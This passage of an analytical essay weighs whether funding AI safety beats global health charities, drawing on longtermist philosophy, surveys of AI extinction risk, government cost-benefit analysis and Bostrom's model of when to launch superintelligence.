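Wilkinson's main arguments are about consistency. Suppose a woman would rather save one life for certain than take a one in a trillion chance of saving any number of lives. Would she also rather cure one headache for certain than take the long shot? If she wouldn't, then her ranking changes when the sure benefit grows from a headache to a life, even if the long shot's prize grows by the same factor and its odds stay the same. He thinks two pairs of gambles with the same structure should get the same ranking. If she would prefer any sure benefit to the long shot, however trivial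 the benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities at which she has a bizarre preference: she would not give up a trivial benefit at the slightly higher probability for an astronomical one at the slightly lower.

He also revives an objection that Parfit made famous. On many views that avoid fanaticism, a donor might have to study how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing between the nets and the positronium research, because the ancient Egyptians' wellbeing counts towards the world's total and could change which choice is better.

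These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but they do little to support work on AI. A consistent fanatic might not put AI first, since a tiny chance of infinitely many blissful lives would outrank preventing any finite loss. A longtermist who wants to fund AI safety rather than positronium computers or a religious mission has to explain why the fanatic's reasoning applies to AI safety but not to the alternatives.

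### How much longtermism relies on long shots

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examined how far the longtermist argument depends on such bets. He assumed total utilitarianism and expected-value reasoning, and compared two ways to spend $1 million. One buys about 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future. The other lowers the chance that humanity will die out within the next thousand years.

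Tarsney chose a very low estimate of how much a million-dollar donation could improve humanity's chance of survival, to make the case for longtermism harder. He supposed that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone spent all their working time on it for a thousand years, a total of 10<sup>16</sup> hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those hours. If every hour contributes equally, the donation has a one in 50 trillion chance of saving humanity.

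The result then depends mostly on how long the benefit lasts. Each year, some event might make the donation irrelevant, for instance because a later catastrophe kills everyone anyway or because another civilisation would have replaced humanity. Tarsney calculated how rare such events must be for the longtermist gift to do more good:

| Model of the future | Yearly chance of such an event must be below |
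|---|---|
| Humanity stays in the solar system and its total wellbeing stays constant | 1 in 83 million |
| Humanity starts settling other stars in about a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light | 1 in 7,400 |

The limit is easier to meet in the second model because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Less pessimistic assumptions also make it easier to meet. If $1 million had a one in ten billion chance of saving humanity, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much wellbeing as Earth does now, the limit in the first model would be 0.6% a year.

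Uncertainty about the future strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose someone assigns a one in a thousand chance to space settlement, and the same chance to a future so safe that events that would undo a longtermist gift's effect happen at most once in a million years. Even with Tarsney's very low estimate of the chance that the gift saves humanity, it then has at least 47 times the expected value of the near-term gift. But almost all of that value comes from the case in which the gift saves humanity, people settle space, and the future is that safe, and the chance of this is one in 50 quintillion.

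Tarsney doesn't think everyone has to accept odds like these. Someone who thinks that spending $1 million has a one in ten million chance of saving humanity, and that a long and populous future is more likely than not, could base the longtermist case on probabilities of around one in 100 million. Whether longtermists need to accept fanaticism therefore depends partly on unknown facts about the future.

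### The chance of extinction

Tarsney's tiny probabilities are the chances that a donor will prevent extinction. The debate often confuses these with the chance of extinction itself, but most estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are not tiny.

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which papers from 2026 still use for comparison. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The question set no date, and it covered more than extinction, since people might survive under the permanent control of machines.

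*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports more alarming answers to other questions in the survey, with between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a figure that matches the lower one, from a question that told respondents to assume AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. A researcher who doubts that assumption could give a high probability on that question and a low one on a question that doesn't include it.

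Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers and roughly one in seven responded, so worried researchers may be over-represented. The results depend on who answers. When the organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

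More recent evidence leaves the probability uncertain. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But models that learned from much of the same text would tend to agree whether or not they were right. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with quite different estimates of the risk could share that policy view.

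An estimate of a 5% risk of extinction from AI may be wrong, but 5% is far higher than the probabilities that Pascal's mugger relies on. Acting on a risk that high isn't fanatical, just as it isn't fanatical to refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

### The chance of preventing it

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a donor who gives $1 million to a safety project has a one in ten million chance of preventing this. Her gift lowers the risk from 5% to 4.99999%. With eight billion people alive, it saves 800 lives in expectation (8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−7</sup>), but there is a 99.99999% chance that it saves nobody from extinction.

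One in ten million is a guess, but not an unusual one. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about research at Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) says specialists typically expect an effective project to lower existential risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. That is between one in 100 million and one in a million per $1 million. On Tarsney's very low estimate, a $1 million gift would save 0.00016 people in expectation. Both calculations could use a 5% chance of extinction, so agreeing about the danger doesn't settle whether a donation is worthwhile.

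People often confuse the chance of an AI catastrophe with the chance that one donor will prevent it. A critic who says that effective altruists are acting on a one in ten million chance may be right about a single donor, but it doesn't follow that the world can ignore the danger. Nor does an effective altruist show that her own donation will achieve anything by citing the 5% figure.

### Voting and other collective efforts

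People often act on small chances of making a difference. Suppose a voter thinks the margin in an election could be anything up to five million votes either way, with every margin equally likely. The chance that her vote decides the result is about one in ten million. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, the expected benefit of her vote is $3,000 in total. Many people would consider it public-spirited rather than fanatical to vote for that reason.

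Daniel Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a principle that counts against mainstream longtermist projects but not against voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it is naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

Small contributions can also add up. If 10,000 donors each give $1 million, and each gift has the same effect, together they lower the risk from 5% to 4.9%. That is a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone alive. If each donor decides not to give because her own effect is too small, they lose that chance.

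One weakness of the comparison with voting is that we know how votes combine to elect a government, but not how safety projects combine to control a superintelligent machine, or whether they can. A project can also backfire, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. In one scenario from Rethink Priorities, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all, and if it does, a 45% chance of increasing it. Clatterbuck concludes that unless a project is expected to lower the risk substantially, the chance of backfiring can decide whether it is worth funding.

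### Two kinds of risk aversion

Only a minority of effective altruists call themselves risk-neutral. Risk aversion can count for or against long shots, depending on which risk a person wants to avoid. Clatterbuck reports that some risk-averse models favored work on existential risk even more strongly than expected value did, while others favored causes such as global health.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, in which people may give extra weight to worse outcomes, helps explain how this can happen. For a gamble that yields either something or nothing, one simple way to do this is to square the chance of winning, so that a 50% chance of saving 100 lives counts as 25 lives rather than 50.

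A person who is averse to bad outcomes applies this rule to the fate of the world. The worst outcome is that everyone dies, so she gives extra weight to preventing it. A person who is averse to making no difference applies the rule to what her own gift achieves. She wants to avoid wasting her money, and the safety project will almost certainly waste it. The table continues the $1 million example and assumes that malaria nets would save 250 people, provided humanity survives:

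| Attitude | Value of AI safety (in lives) | Value of malaria nets (in lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 800 | 238 |
| Averse to bad outcomes | 1,520 | 226 |
| Averse to making no difference | 0.00008 | 226 |

Aversion to bad outcomes nearly doubles the value of the safety project, while aversion to making no difference reduces it almost to nothing. Two people with these different aversions can agree about every fact and the value of every life.

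Counting future people can restore the case for AI safety work even for someone who hates to waste money. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> people, Bostrom's figure for a long future on Earth, the safety project is worth 100 lives to her, which is still less than the nets are worth. If it holds 10<sup>24</sup>, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the project is worth ten billion. As Beckstead and Thomas note, risk aversion of Buchak's kind doesn't prevent recklessness unless there is also a limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Without that limit, it only means that the payoff must be larger for a long shot to be worth taking.

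A donor who would rather save 250 people for certain understandably wants to make a difference personally, but the people at risk have no reason to care whose money saves them. If an altruist wants things to go well for others, aversion to bad outcomes seems to fit that aim better than aversion to making no difference oneself.

### A risk-averse case for earlier extinction

Aversion to bad outcomes favors preventing extinction only if extinction is the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes a worse future, in which ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small elite. He treats this future as exactly as bad as an equally long and populous happy future would be good.

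In Pettigrew's example, the happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion. Someone who maximizes expected value should support the Happy Future Fund, his name for a charity that works to prevent extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

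Now suppose she is moderately risk-averse. She would rather be sure of seeing about 36 new species of bird than take a 50% chance of seeing 100. In Buchak's theory, we can represent this by raising the probability of doing at least a given amount of good to the power of 1.5. The happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from one in ten million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so she should prefer the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

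Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who are not risk-averse themselves may have to make the same choice on behalf of others. He compares such a person to a lead climber roped to a group on a dangerous mountain. If several members of the group would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks she should turn back, even if most would carry on. But he leaves open whether his argument justifies hastening extinction or shows that something is wrong with the longtermist's values.

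Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very risk-averse person should try to make a miserable future less likely without ending humanity, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. They argue that, whatever a person's attitude to risk, replacing possible misery with possible happiness is better than replacing it with extinction. They add that people are unlikely to die out voluntarily, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably need means such as war or engineered diseases, which could themselves lead to a miserable future. They also explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that the leader should not expose others to serious harm without their consent.

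Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply is convincing as practical advice, but it doesn't restore the simple link between utilitarianism and the fear of extinction. Pettigrew accepts the utilitarian's view of what is valuable and changes only the attitude to risk, and that change reverses the recommendation. A risk-averse utilitarian who follows Kowalczyk and Venkatesh might still work on AI, but to stop a dictator from using it rather than to keep humanity alive.

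### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million still has a strong reason to want AI companies to be careful if AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. She can also support an international agreement that would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, because it has a 1% chance of saving everyone. She only has to reject arguments that rest on one-in-50-quintillion chances of a vast future in space.

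The priority claim is harder to assess. Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below some threshold. If she judges only her own $1 million gift to an AI safety project, which has a one in ten million chance of success, she should ignore that chance and buy malaria nets instead. By the same reasoning she shouldn't vote, because a single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election. If she instead judges what she and 9,999 similar donors can do together, the chance is one in a thousand and she can give to the safety project. Her decision depends on which gifts she groups together, and lowering the threshold doesn't change that. With a threshold of one in a billion, her gift would count if she made it all at once, but not if she split it into a thousand gifts of $1,000 and judged each separately, even though the money would have the same effect.

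## What reducing the risk is worth to people alive today

Extinction would kill everyone now alive. Many governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on making their citizens slightly less likely to die. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists say the group values a statistical life at $10 million. American agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million.

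Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations are given no weight. If they are right, a government can take the danger from AI seriously without accepting longtermism, let alone total utilitarianism.

### The case for government spending

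Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A constant risk at that level comes to about 1.85% per decade. Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next ten years is at least five-ninths of that, or about 1%. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

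They then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

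These figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. To make a reduction of 0.1 percentage points plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and suggest, without data, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They can defend the pandemic measures, which account for about $300 billion of the cost, from experience, because Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. There is no similar record for AI, which would receive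 at most $10 billion, and they don't estimate separately what that money would achieve. On their cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. They also treat Ord's 10% estimate for AI as if every AI catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, although his figure includes outcomes that many people might survive.

Officials might decide that such estimates are too uncertain to use. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths it prevents by limiting fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain. Scientists know far more about how air pollution kills people than about how a superintelligent machine might.

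### Why the longtermist argument asks for too much

Shulman and Thornley also think the best-known longtermist argument is a poor guide for governments because it goes too far. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that posed even a slight danger, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

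They argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much. The most effective measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and each new measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

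This is plausible for pandemics. For AI, the measure that lowers the risk most might be expensive, such as a worldwide halt to AI development lasting decades. A longtermist could then demand much more than cost-benefit analysis would support.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same method to AI alone. He assumes that AI will arrive, so he leaves out what people would lose by delaying it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

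That figure is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. It also applies the value of a statistical life to a much larger risk than those economists usually derive it from, which are around one in 10,000. Many people would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size but couldn't pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large.

Jones compares the danger to Covid. In 2020, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by going out less and spending less, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to protect themselves. But they could see that Covid was killing people, and they had good reason to think that staying at home would help. The danger from AI is still a forecast, and nobody knows which precautions would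 work.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, which arrives all at once at the end of a period. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in random simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
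| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's control, and each year's worth of GDP halves what remains of the other half. If people spend *G* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5<sup>*G*</sup>

Jones calculates that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in about 65% of the simulations, and no spending is justified in 33%, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with Jones. None of these calculations includes any value for future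 generations.

But these percentages don't fit Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in his model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. His March 2025 draft appears to measure spending in units of ten years' GDP but the value of a life in units of one year's consumption, which overstates the value of life about tenfold. With consistent units, the baseline justifies no spending, and most of the random simulations probably wouldn't either.

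This doesn't defeat the case for spending, because Jones's baseline is also extremely pessimistic about what safety work can achieve. It implies that the first $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about one in nine million. The specialists Clatterbuck describes expect an effective project to lower existential risk by at least one in 100,000 for the same money, about 90 times as much. At $10 million per life for 330 million Americans, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by more than one in 3.3 million. The United States should therefore spend heavily if the specialists' estimate is right and nothing if Jones's baseline is right, though both are guesses.

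### The comparison with malaria nets

Even a good investment for the American government may be a poor use of an altruist's money. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500. The $10 million that an American agency would pay to save one life could save about 1,800 if spent on nets.

Suppose a donor counts everyone now alive equally and gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. She can save one life by spending $5,500 on nets. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so $5,500 spent on AI safety does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in eight billion. For $1 million, the break-even reduction is one in 44 million, and for $1 billion it is one in 44,000, or about 0.0023 percentage points.

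What that requires of a safety project depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The table shows what fraction of the risk $1 billion would have to remove, both to satisfy the American government's test at $10 million per life and to match the nets:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | To pass the US test | To match malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 53 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 440 |
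| 5% | 1 in 165,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 20% | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 8,800 |

The donor's standard is 75 times as demanding as the government's, and close to what people in the field think they can achieve. The specialists' range implies that $1 million spent on an effective project would save between 80 and 8,000 people now alive, compared with about 180 if spent on nets. AI safety could therefore save less than half as many people as nets, or more than 40 times as many. The range covers all existential risk, so the number of lives saved is lower if some of the catastrophes would leave people alive.

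Some adjustments favor global health. Nets mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 30 or 35 years left. If the donor counts years of life rather than lives, a safety project has to save nearly twice as many expected lives per dollar to match the nets. GiveWell also estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500, and a safety project would have to be even more effective to match that. The easiest safety projects may already have funding, in which case the next $1 million will achieve less than the average.

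Lewis (2018) made an early estimate of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. Counting only people then alive, he estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. That is less than rich countries pay per year of life saved through much of their health care, but about 100 times the cost of saving a year of life with malaria nets. He thought it would be suspicious if work on extinction turned out to be the best option on a person-affecting view as well as on the total view.

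Lewis's result depends heavily on the size and timing of the risk. If the risk is 10% and falls entirely within the next decade, it is 100 times as high in each of those years as he assumed. Removing a hundredth of it for the same money would then cost about $92 per year of life, roughly the same as the nets. Many people who fear AI expect the danger to come that soon. Timing also matters on a person-affecting view because, if the danger is 60 years away, most people alive today will have died of something else first.

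There is no hard data on how well safety work reduces the risk. An altruist who cares only about people alive today can still reasonably put AI safety first, but only if she thinks the risk is fairly high and near-term and is optimistic about what her money can do. If she is unsure about either, she can just as reasonably fund malaria nets instead.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

All these calculations count deaths. Some effective altruists object that counting deaths leaves out existential risks that might kill few people now alive, such as permanent tyranny or a permanent loss of technology. Most of the harm from these risks would fall on future generations, so someone who gives those generations no weight can't count it.

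But people alive at the start of such a catastrophe would also suffer from it. A woman of 30 who faces another 50 years under a dictator has a strong reason to prevent his rise, and so do her parents. She can also care about her grandchildren without being a longtermist. But without some concern for the distant future, she has no reason to think that a tyranny lasting a million years would be much worse than one lasting a century. So the objection shows that longtermism makes a difference, but it doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction.

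Much of the work that could prevent powerful AI from killing everyone, such as research on keeping it under human control, could also prevent it from ruling them. The difference matters more for refuges, which might allow a few thousand people to survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save almost nobody now alive, so the ordinary cost-benefit test gives governments little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral beliefs. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year to protect humanity's future, their government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

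### How cost-benefit analysis adds up consequences

A critic could say that cost-benefit analysis is itself a form of consequentialism. Analysts who use it judge a policy by its results, add up the benefits to different people, and approve the policy if the total exceeds the cost, even if the people who gain are not the ones who pay.

The case for Shulman and Thornley's package relies less on this kind of addition than it might seem to. The package would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, the lower risk of death is worth nearly $2,000 to the average person, after discounting, so someone who cared only about herself could accept the package. The addition matters for people far from average, such as a man of 90 who has few years left to protect, or a poor family that would rather spend the money on rent. Cost-benefit analysis allows other people's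 gains to outweigh their losses, and a contractualist might object to that.

A utilitarian would object to other features of the method. It measures benefits by what people would pay rather than by how much better their lives become. American agencies mostly count benefits to Americans, so they often assign no value to preventing a foreigner's death. They also discount future benefits, by as much as 7% a year in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. At that rate, preventing a death 50 years from now is worth about a thirtieth as much as preventing one today.

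People can also accept the method for some decisions and reject it for others. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Yet the Clean Air Act directs the government to limit air pollution without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health, as Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains. A voter who supports both policies could want her government to spend more on AI safety because the benefits exceed the costs, and still believe that no company may endanger her life without her consent, however much everyone else would benefit.

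## Why the interests of people alive today can favor faster AI

Cost-benefit analysis includes the deaths that a catastrophe would cause, but nearly everyone now alive will die within a hundred years even without one. If advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse aging, some people would lose the chance of a much longer life with each year of delay. Someone who gives no weight to future generations therefore has reason to want AI sooner as well as safer.

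In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these reasons against each other. His 2003 article put safety far ahead of speed because so many people could live in the future, but in the new working paper he counts only people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. She might die on the operating table, but the disease will kill her if she does nothing, and a successful operation would give her many more years in better health. She could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

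### Where the 97% figure comes from

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

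(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general formula uses the yearly death rate without superintelligence (*m*₀) and with it (*m*₁), and the quality of life in each case (*q*₀ and *q*₁). Life expectancy at a constant death rate *m* is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the cutoff is 33%.

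Bostrom does not think a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that calling the figure acceptable could be highly misleading, because the paper's simple model leaves out many important factors. He also wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible ethics.

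### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. Suppose the risk falls by a constant fraction each year, so that a 10% fall takes it from 20% to 18%. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it is about 3%. From a starting risk *p*₀, the wait is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years, or zero if the risk is already low enough.

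The table gives some of the best delays under different assumptions:

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | All years count equally | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | Same, with diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
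| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

Discounting favors delay in the basic model because most of the benefit comes centuries from now. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favor speed, because an impatient person wants the better years to start soon.

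Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects a long life. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which doubling the (discounted) length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. Using this curve lengthens most of the delays slightly.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year until then. The best policy is to pause for about nine months once AGI arrives. If people could also speed up its arrival, they should build it as soon as possible, pause, and launch it 1.3 years from now. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could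 do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work into secret military programs.

The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

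His model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, though. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that their death rate never changes, which means 2.5% of them die each year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are far from old age. At roughly that death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about ten years rather than eight months.

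### Wealth against extinction

Before modeling spending on AI safety, the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In the simple model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Over 40 years, incomes rise about 50-fold and the chance of extinction reaches about a third (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 33%).

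Whether that is a good bet depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a person accepts the one-in-three risk. But if the yearly risk doubles, she should never use the AI, according to an article from SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where Jones is a fellow. For a more risk-averse person, each doubling might add only half as much wellbeing as the one before, so even unlimited wealth would add a limited amount. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he puts the highest risk such people would accept at 2% or less.

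If AI also halved death rates, even the more risk-averse person would accept about a 25% risk of extinction, because she already has most of what money can buy and wants more years in which to enjoy it. Jones assumes that she cares only about her total risk of death, not whether she dies of cancer or because of AI. Bostrom's model shares this feature, and in both models extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

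Discounting has a different effect when the benefits come before the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that faster growth can then outweigh even certain extinction at a later date, but only if people discount the future.

In these models, the people who build AI may also accept more risk than everyone else. Jones notes that AI entrepreneurs may be less risk-averse than the average person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A developer who cares only about living longer has no reason to consider the generations that would never exist if the gamble failed.

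### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's results assume that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If a successful launch had only a 1% chance of doing so and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, average life expectancy after it would be 53.6 years. The simplest model would still favor launching at any risk below 25%, which looks like the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging. With a 3% discount rate, the cutoff falls to about 0.8%.

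Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also asked who would receive the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires received them, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. But access has to be extremely unequal to lower the acceptable risk this much. If one person in ten received the treatments, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would still be 77%.

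Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer delay worthwhile, because fewer people would die while waiting. If people could expect age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Another objected that he treats death as the worst outcome, even though a small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

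In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that aligned superintelligence could greatly extend human life. He objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Many people, including Häggström himself, want humanity to continue after they die. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and some of Bostrom's readers think people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

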